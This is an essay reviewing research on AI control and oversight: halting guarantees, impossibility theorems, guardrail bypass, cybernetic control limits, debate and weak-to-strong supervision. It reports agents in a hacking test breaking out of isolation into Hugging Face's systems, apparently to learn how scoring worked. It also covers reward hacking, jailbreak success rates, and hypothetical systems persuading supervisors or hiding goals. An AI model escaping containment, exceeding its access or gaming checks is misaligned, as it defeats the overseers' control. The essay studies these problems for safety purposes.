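*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are certain to halt. Ordinary neural networks already halt on every input, because they carry out a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle check the output for all 2^L possible inputs. But there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

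An easier option is to filter the network's outputs. A second program, the judge, looks at each input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system returns a harmless standard reply instead. Nobody has to predict what the network will do, because the system releases none of its outputs without the judge's approval, though this guarantee covers only what the judge tests for.

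The guarantee weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does inside an AI agent. The agent might never halt, even though each step does. Stopping it after a fixed number of steps would solve that problem, but a judge that checks each output separately could still approve fifty small bank transfers that together empty an account.

Melo and colleagues also consider giving the system a reason to stop, with the utility function

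U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*),

where R(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and C(*t*) is a cost that keeps rising with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This depends on the system actually maximising U, and training a system on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A counter outside the system works whatever the system is trying to do, as long as the system can't change it.

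Halting also doesn't prevent harm, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A program can send a dangerous message in its first second and then stop. The word "resolve" in their title is fair only in the sense that they turn a question with no general answer into one that a large enough computer could answer.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a system able to rewrite itself won't remain the finite system that somebody checked. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide, for every change a system might make to itself, whether the system will still be safe afterwards. He infers from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

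That inference is too strong. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its outputs that it cannot reach. Its behaviour can keep changing indefinitely, but no output that the filter rejects will get out. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. They are in his sense, but a system doesn't need to be able to become every possible program to outperform people at nearly every cognitive task.

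### The cost of agreeing on goals

Even a harmless, cooperative system has to find out what people want. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long this takes and when it is computationally feasible. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), describes N agents, some of them human, who must reach approximate agreement on M objectives. Their views on each objective must end up within ε of one another with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

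Nayebi proves a lower bound on how much agents must communicate. Once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of intelligence or computing power removes the need for this communication. A simple example suggests why. If 1,000 people have unrelated views on 100 objectives, and stating each view to within a thousandth takes about ten bits, they must convey about a million bits in total. A more intelligent listener can't reduce that number, because the information isn't available anywhere else. In reality people's views overlap, so a system could guess many of them from a few.

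A second result concerns reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what people wanted. Nayebi finds that when there are very many possible situations and only a limited number of samples, reward hacking is inevitable in some situations, because the samples miss rare ones where mistakes are very harmful. If one situation in a million is disastrous, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Nayebi concludes that people should focus oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

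These requirements make agreement difficult but not impossible, and people can reduce them by seeking agreement on fewer objectives. Agreeing on everything humans value may be hopeless, but agreeing that a system must stop when its operator presses a button involves only one objective. The analysis assumes the agents are trying to agree, so it doesn't show how much harder the problem would be with a system that was lying.

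### Broader claims of impossibility

A theorem about safety applies to specific systems, a specific property and a specific standard of certainty. People who claim that control is impossible often cite such a theorem even though their claim differs from it in one of these three respects.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* gives a very short argument that no AI can obey every order. If a fully obedient AI is given the order "Disobey!", obeying the order would mean disobeying it. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to animals and people, and it concerns literal obedience to all possible orders, including contradictory ones. An operator who wants a system to shut down doesn't need it to obey contradictory orders.

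Yampolskiy also considers looser kinds of control. An AI told to stop the car might brake at once in the middle of a motorway, wait for a safe place, or decide for itself where the passenger ought to go. He argues that people give up either safety or control with each option. This describes the trade-off reasonably well, but it doesn't show that every option is unacceptable. Most passengers would be happy with a car that waits for a safe place to stop.

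*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses results by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a system expressive enough to run any program need not run an unpredictable one. For example, a computer that could search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture may only ever be used to calculate wages.

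Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a more specific claim. Companies use guardrails to block requests that break their policies, such as requests for instructions for making a bomb. Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, argues that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. His proof follows a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and concerns statements of the form

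"every program that outputs *x* is more than *n* bits long",

where *x* is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of some prompts. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of it for one of them. A program could then search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and output it. For a large enough *n*, the search program is itself shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement it has just found a proof of. So the checker can never verify such a proof.

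The checker can't prove that a prompt has no short description. Whether the prompt is forbidden is a separate question, which the search program must be able to answer from the start because it searches only forbidden prompts. The theorem would hold even for a guardrail that blocked every prompt and so let nothing harmful through. Vassilev also offers a version for systems that accept only prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the unprovable statement is false, but the theorem requires a true one.

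Vassilev may still be right that attackers will keep finding ways past guardrails. He cites a public competition in which most individual attacks on AI agents failed, but attackers could get nearly every agent to break its rules within about 100 attempts. These results are good evidence about existing guardrails, and stronger support than the theorem for his advice to keep updating them.

### Stating harm and modelling the world

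All the proofs about harmful programs take the harmful event as given. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an operation called HarmHumans(), and Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is not a model of harm. Real programs don't have such an operation. A program sends an email the same way whether the email contains a party invitation or a blackmail threat. Melo and colleagues identify defining the judge as the main practical difficulty with the output filter.

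Harm also depends on what happens after the program has acted. Engineers might prove that the software in an insulin pump never delivers more than five units in an hour. The proof doesn't show that five units is safe for a particular patient, or that the nurse filled the pump with insulin of the right strength. They could extend the proof to cover both by adding assumptions about patients and nurses, but then somebody has to check whether the assumptions are true.

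Even assumptions about the hardware can fail. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change bits in the next row. A program could therefore change a protected part of memory despite a correct proof that it never writes there. Such a gap between the proof's assumptions and the hardware might go unnoticed for years in an ordinary program, but a system much more capable than its designers might look for one.

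Demanding certainty makes the definition even harder. Almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a death, so a rule against doing anything that might harm someone would forbid almost everything. A usable rule has to specify how much risk is acceptable and over what period. Checking whether a program follows that rule requires forecasts about people and events, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

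Proving a narrow claim about a program, such as that it can send data only to approved addresses, is far easier than proving that the program is safe. But a system that can write only to its supervisors would satisfy that rule even if it persuaded one of them to copy its files to a public server.

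## What a controller must know and be able to do

People who can't prove that a program is safe can still watch it while it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in cybernetics have studied what this takes since the 1940s, treating the control of thermostats, animals and companies as versions of the same problem. Their results don't depend on what a system is made of, so they also apply to a superintelligence.

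### What it means to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people who write about losing control of AI never define control. Most seem to use "loss of control" to mean that nobody could constrain an AI system's actions any more. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which nobody can reliably win.

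On this view, making an AI system obey is only one way of staying in control. A delivery company gets its parcels delivered without steering its lorries, and people might likewise get what they need from AI systems they don't direct step by step. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts.

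Using this definition requires saying who is in control, and of what. When a driver steals a lorryload of parcels, the company loses control of its delivery, but the driver is in control of his own plan. If an AI system gradually shaped everything a person wanted and then helped her get it, she would be setting goals and achieving them, but it would be unclear from the definition alone whether she was in control.

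To succeed reliably, a controller must repeatedly sense, decide and act, and a failure at any of these steps can break the loop. On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software did not classify her as a pedestrian.

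Control also comes in degrees. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late. Losing a compartment, the ship and the passengers are failures at different levels, and each led to the next only because another safeguard was missing. Chin and colleagues describe a milder case from December 2025, when an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service. The outage lasted over 13 hours, but Amazon did not permanently lose the ability to run its service.

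### Counting responses

A controller with too few responses cannot hold a system to one outcome, however well it chooses among them. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published this as the law of requisite variety in 1956, using "variety" to mean the number of different things that can happen or that a controller can do.

A dial has 64 positions, numbered from 0 to 63. A disturbance turns it from 0 to any position, and the controller tries to return it to 0 by turning it back zero to seven places, which gives her eight possible responses. For any one response, different disturbances leave the dial in different positions. Each final position can therefore result from at most eight disturbances, one for each response, so the 64 disturbances must lead to at least eight final positions. The controller can achieve that minimum by always turning the dial back to the nearest multiple of eight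 at or below its position, but she can return it to 0 after only eight of the 64 disturbances. Measured in bits, the disturbance has six bits of variety and the response has three, so at least three bits remain in the result.

This is only a minimum, because a controller with 64 responses can still choose the wrong one, respond too late or refuse to respond. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do, as with a powerful heater that its owner has set never to run at full power. Timing matters as much as strength. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the boiler is, and an air defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once.

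Under the law, a controller needs enough responses to counter the disturbances that reach the thing she cares about, not everything the system can think of. The law is therefore less discouraging than it looks for controlling a superintelligence, even though such a system would have more options than people in nearly every domain.

### How a weaker controller can succeed

If somebody fits a stop to the dial so that it can't turn past 7, the same eight responses are enough to return it to 0 every time. The stop reduces the number of positions the controller has to handle, so she can succeed without becoming any cleverer.

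Limiting an AI agent's commands rules out more possible sequences as tasks get longer. An agent that can choose among 64 commands has over a billion possible sequences of five commands, while an agent with eight commands has 32,768. Preparing a response to each of those 32,768 sequences would still take an operator a lot of work, but a computer could check them all.

A controller can also use a response that leads to the same result whatever the disturbance was. A spring that snaps the dial back to 0 deals with all 64 disturbances. The law allows this because it applies only when different disturbances lead to different results under the same response. A circuit breaker works this way, cutting the power without identifying the fault, and so does the club player who closes her laptop in the middle of a lost game. Switching off an AI system works only if the controller acts in time, the system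 can't disable the switch, and people can live without the system, which may no longer be true once a hospital or a power grid relies on it.

A controller can also set looser requirements. A company that only needs its parcels to arrive by Friday can accept thousands of different routes and has to respond only when a lorry is going to be late.

People can easily undercount the actions that a restricted system has left. An agent that can only send messages to one person, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, can choose among 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, and some of them might persuade the reader to do things that the agent can't. An agent that can answer only yes or no has two possible outputs, so restricting the form of an agent's answers would reduce its influence much more than restricting whom it can write to.

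Chin and colleagues also point out that rules keeping a subordinate's actions in line with its superior's goals usually reduce the subordinate's ability to deal with surprises. For example, a company that forbids its drivers to leave the planned route can't deliver parcels when a road on it closes. This matters for very capable AI systems because people mostly want them for problems they haven't anticipated. An agent with eight commands can't do a job that needs a ninth, so its operators will have an ongoing reason to add one.

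### Does a good controller need a model?

A controller must also know which response fits which disturbance. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that this always requires a model. Over 1,700 later works cite the paper, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but readers disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

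The theorem concerns a system in some state *s*, a regulator that makes a response *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if its outcomes vary as little as possible, using the measure H from the chess example. Now imagine a regulator that, in one particular state, sometimes gives a response leading to outcome A and sometimes a response leading to outcome B. If A happens 60% of the time overall and B 40%, H is 0.97 bits. By choosing A more often in that state, the regulator might change the split to 70% and 30%, which lowers H to 0.88. So a regulator that already has the lowest possible H can't be mixing outcomes in this way. All the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. What remains is a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state,

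*h*: S → R,

and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A lamp that comes on whenever it is dark would count as a model of the sky, because a fixed rule links its state to the sky's. A regulator can also keep variation low and still fail. A heating system that keeps every room at exactly 5°C all winter has an H of zero. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models, though they call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

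The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that copies the state as its response would count as a model without inferring anything. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that results like this are no evidence that an agent needs an internal model.

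Wentworth also repaired the theorem. His regulator gets its information in two parts. It has to store a summary of the first part, and it decides only after the second part arrives. A ship's navigator faces a similar problem if she works out the ship's position as well as she can, leaves a note for a colleague and goes to bed. If he will have to decide only whether to drop anchor, one word is enough. But if he may face any decision that depends on the ship's position, she has to write down every place the ship might be and how likely each one is.

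The repaired theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until later.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can pose many different problems, enough that any difference in what the regulator believes about the system would change its best decision in at least one of them.

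Under these conditions, the summary must contain exactly the probabilities that the early information supports for each state of the system. Such a summary is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* addresses a different gap in the original theorem by extending its proof to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

The fourth condition matters most for control. A regulator that faces one unchanging problem may need only a rule as simple as the lamp's. An operator who only has to cut the power when a meter passes a red line doesn't need to understand the machine, but she needs to know far more about it if she wants to steer it towards whatever goal she may have next week.

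How much a controller needs to know also depends on whether she acts before or after an error. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to their causes. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain triggers heat production only after its blood cools, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger the same response before the blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, since there must be an error to respond to. That is good enough for a bank that can reverse a wrong transfer the next morning. But where the first error might be irreversible, the controller needs to act before it happens, so she has to know what tends to cause errors.

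### Competent agents have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a certain setting, an agent that is good at many different tasks must model the world. Some AI researchers have hoped that machines could avoid this. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can simply keep looking at it and reacting.

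Their environment is a Markov decision process, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems, but without rewards. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and a world model is an estimate of every such P. An observer can set the agent goals with up to *n* stages, such as reaching the loading bay, then picking up a box, then finding an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From the choices of such an agent, the observer can estimate every P with an error of at most

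√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, for goals with up to 101 stages. For goals with up to 1,001 stages, it is at most √(0.5/900), or about 0.024. The table also includes a very unreliable agent and a rare event.

| P | δ | Largest error, *n* = 101 | Largest error, *n* = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
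| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |

The observer gets these estimates by making the agent choose between two bets. For example, a warehouse robot might use a door that sometimes sticks. The observer tells the robot that it can succeed either by turning left now, if the door then opens on at most *k* of the next 100 tries, or by turning right now, if the door opens on more than *k*. If *k* is 90, a competent robot turns left, and if *k* is 10, it turns right. If the observer tries every value of *k* and the robot switches at about 50, she can conclude that the door opens about half the time, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

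An agent could not make these choices well unless its behaviour depended on P, so the information must be somewhere in the agent, however its developers built and trained it. The proof assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

The other assumptions are more demanding. The environment must be finite, its probabilities must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same situation. Real environments break all of these conditions to some extent. For example, a robot that has dropped a vase can't return to a state in which it hasn't. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that badly violated the competence assumption, and still recovered accurate models. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle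 goals with more stages.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that end with the next state even when we can't infer useful limits on any of the probabilities from its choices. Such an agent only needs to rank its actions, so it doesn't need to know how likely each is to work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the assumptions, with proofs that cover agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, δ has to be below a half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets does at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker for random agents. With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and goals of up to 201 stages,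 the largest error is about 0.08 for a random agent and 0.05 for one that isn't random. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to be good at far fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem required.

### Using an extracted model

Operators can run a copy of a capable system to see its plan for an unfamiliar machine, but this won't tell them what the machine does. If they had the system's world model, they could work out what would happen at each step, according to the system's knowledge, without building anything.

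The theorem's guarantee is weakest for rare disasters, which operators would most like to learn about. The bottom row of the table shows that for an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the error bound at 101 stages is almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard of competence without knowing whether an action causes an explosion once in a thousand times or never.

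Another problem is that the extracted model, a list of probabilities, may be far too long for anyone to read. A small chemical plant with 30 valves, each open or shut, has about a billion states. If an operator can turn any one valve at each step, the list needs at least 32 billion entries. Reading one entry per second would take about a thousand years, and the reader would learn what tends to follow what, but not why. A computer could search the list for dangerous states if somebody had described them in the terms the list uses.

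The method also requires a system that does its best at whatever goal the observer sets. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which uses a goal and a world model to work out what to do, and with inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. The new method infers the world model from the behaviour and the goal. If the system secretly had another goal, the observer would be starting from a false premise, and the system might choose whichever bets served that other goal.

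### Speed, complexity and access

In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that no such technique would let people control a superintelligence. He says meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that control is adversarial by nature, so people would be competing with something faster and more strategic than they are. He adds that the differences in speed and complexity would be a problem even if the system shared people's goals.

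Aguirre suggests in his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 300 times human speed, a system would do 100 days' worth of thinking while its supervisor slept for eight hours. When she woke, its latest decision would depend on earlier ones she had never seen. She could still reject it, but she might not understand what she was rejecting. The information she brought to the control loop would be out of date before she could act on it.

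Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is more hopeful about constraining such a system. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses "control" for the set of actions that a system has the permission and the means to carry out. He scores a system's intelligence I, its relevant knowledge K and its control C from 0 to 1, and breaks down its impact on the world as

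IKC + KC + C.

Every term contains C, so halving a system's control halves its impact. If K is 0.5, raising intelligence from zero to its maximum increases the sum only from 1.5C to 2C. Luuk concludes that people should focus on restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can read.

The formula illustrates that conclusion but doesn't support it, because Luuk chose to make control multiply everything else. It also holds C fixed, although a very intelligent system might increase its own control by finding a flaw in its restrictions or persuading someone to lift them. Luuk elsewhere includes this as a step toward catastrophe, and accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure.

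His argument about experiments is stronger. Intelligence helps a researcher choose which ideas to test, but a chemical reaction takes the same time whoever runs it. In Luuk's model, an agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, it picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. With *r* at 0.01, an agent with a β of 0.9 finds useful ideas about 8.3 times as fast as an agent with a β of 0.1. However rare useful ideas become, the advantage never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine. In his simulations, even an agent that always picked the best idea took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

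Some of this follows from how Luuk set up the model, in which intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests next. A real superintelligence might also run a thousand tests at once, design a quicker test, or learn more from each result. The ceiling of nine depends on the agents he compares, and another pair in his simulations has a ceiling of 1,000. Still, it is hard to see how these abilities would let a system skip experiments altogether, and chaos is a separate reason to think it couldn't replace them all with calculation.

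Luuk also found that the most intelligent agents lost the largest share of their advantage when approvals were compulsory. If a task takes one agent an hour and another nine hours, and both have to wait three hours for a signature, they take four hours and 12, so a ninefold advantage becomes threefold. In his digital simulation, adding approvals reduced the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. But waiting only slows an agent down, and to stop a harmful action, the person who signs has to recognise it.

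Aguirre and Luuk disagree less than they seem to. Luuk's restrictions would provide one of Aguirre's five parts, limits on behaviour, and might help with shutdown. They wouldn't let anyone understand the system or change its goals. For a system with a narrow job, such as suggesting molecules that chemists then make and test by hand, limits may be enough, and the system could take few actions however fast it was. Managing a company or defending a computer network requires wide access and quick action, so Aguirre's worry about speed applies in full. Luuk acknowledges that the protection is weaker where everything happens in software, and recommends designs that deliberately include a slow physical step.

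### A failure below superintelligence

In July 2026, a software restriction failed when AI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents for their hacking ability. They were very good at hacking, but nobody claims they were superintelligent.

The isolation was meant to limit the agents as the stop limits the dial, but it failed. Sensing failed too. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents. OpenAI had lost control of a test and Hugging Face had lost control of part of its systems, but neither was close to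 a permanent loss of human control over AI.

METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour (August 2026) and found that hundreds of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. This is only one incident, but it looks more like steady pursuit of an unintended aim than the random scatter in Hägele and colleagues' experiments.

Luuk could point out that the agents did harm through access they should not have had, and that better barriers would have prevented it. Aguirre could reply that the barriers failed against opponents far weaker than the ones he has in mind. Both would be right. Aguirre also worries about speed, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack. In that time, a system running at 300 times human speed would do nearly six years' worth of human thinking.

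## Overseers weaker than the system they judge

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges the outputs or actions of a more capable AI system. Barriers and compulsory approvals still require an overseer to recognise harmful plans. Most proposals for weak overseers rely on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

### Where checking is easier than finding

The asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it is clearest for formal proofs. Mathematicians may need centuries to find a proof, but if they write it in a formal language, where each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, a short program can check it. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a superintelligence's proof would be no harder to check than a student's proof of the same length.

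Suppose a system proposes a new national pension scheme. An overseer can check the arithmetic, but the scheme's effects depend on how people respond to it over the next 30 years. Predicting that takes much the same skill as designing the scheme. If she waits to see what happens, she will discover any mistake only after a generation has retired under the scheme.

Computer scientists have a precise version of this distinction. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to tasks that people can do themselves and NP to tasks that they can't do but can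 recognise when done well, such as making a robot do a backflip. Some tasks are hard even to judge. For example, nobody can directly judge a Go move suggested by AlphaZero without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some tasks without a clear standard are still easy to judge. For example, people can't define exactly what a bus looks like but rarely fail to spot one in a photograph. It is much harder to decide what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system. Physicists once wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and later experiments corrected them. AI developers who make a comparable mistake may discover it only by releasing a dangerous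 system.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that any false claim would give the opponent something to attack, and that the argument would narrow until the judge could settle it.

Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no error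 to point out.

The judge sees only a small part of the argument. A complete justification would cover every number below a million, but the debate follows a single path through it, and Bob chooses the path that is worst for Alice.

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and probably much more. It includes perfect play in versions of Go that limit the number of moves. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from an optimally played debate of polynomial length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of points the judge needs to inspect in such a debate grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly constant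 number.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which may take unlimited computation, and try only to beat each other. The judge must never make a mistake about the final point. In practice, the debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but we can't design human judges, who have biases such as a tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

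Whether debate favours the truth depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. In a small experiment, they trained a judge to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. But the players' only advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole image, which isn't the same as being more intelligent.

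Repeated halving also works less well when chance is involved. Alice and Bob can use it to check a simulation in which each step has only one possible result. If each step includes some randomness, every step of a false history may look plausible even though the history as a whole is very improbable. Many questions about what a plan will do in the world involve this kind of randomness.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

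Bob can know that Alice is wrong and still lose the debate. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters can use fast tests to learn that it isn't, but as with the encryption keys discussed earlier, neither can find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. Bob has to choose the range where she is wrong, but he can't tell which one it is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also arose in debates between people, though nobody had planned it.

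In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice makes four claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. In a simplified version of the scoring, if Alice says 25% is too low for one of the claims, she gains 75 points if it turns out to be false and loses 25 if it is true. She will be right one time in four, so on average she gains nothing. To gain points on average, she would have to know more than Bob about which claim is false.

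Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, withstand a dishonest Alice with computing power comparable to hers. However, the bound on Bob's computation rises steeply with *q*, the number of parts into which Alice divides each claim. It is proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is about 16,000 for four parts and over ten billion for ten. The method is therefore practical only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

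An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a drug worked in two-thirds of the studies of it. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that depends on precise probabilities for many uncertain parts can have a much higher ρ. Bob can defeat such an argument, even a correct one, by doubting each part a little.

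Like the cautious program checkers described earlier, the protocol thus rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. This is sensible for safety, but an overseer might lose many of the answers she wanted a superintelligence for. The guarantees still require reliable human judgement at the last step and training that actually leads the debaters to the best strategies.

The main theorem in an earlier version of this paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. This was itself an oversight failure, and three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error. Proofs that people write for one another are much harder to check than formal ones, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

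### Learning from a weaker teacher

Instead of judging a strong system's arguments, people could train it on their own imperfect answers and hope that it does better than its teachers. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea with a small AI model in the role of the humans. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the three steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the weak score.
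2. The small model labels new examples, and researchers train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its score is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Researchers train the same large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score).

If the weak score is 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 72, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only copies its teacher has a PGR of 0.

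A student can beat its teacher because it has usually learned most of what it needs beforehand, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The type of mistake the teacher makes matters more than the number. If a teacher mislabels three photographs in ten at random, most labels are still correct and the student can learn the right pattern. If the teacher always calls huskies wolves, the student will probably learn to do so too. Burns and colleagues reduced such copying by adding a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. This improved results on most of their language tasks, but it is useful only when the student is right to disagree with the teacher.

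*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and finds that these limits depend mainly on the teacher's quality and on what the training rewards. The student still needs a good teacher, and too much training makes it copy the teacher's errors. Results also get worse as the gap between teacher and student widens. In the image experiments in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) was high when the teacher was almost as good as the student's ceiling and fell steadily as the teacher got worse.

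A high PGR also doesn't guarantee safety. If the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 100%, a student with a PGR of 0.9 is still wrong 4% of the time, or 40,000 times in a million decisions.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In April 2026, AI agents greatly improved on this measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chat replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

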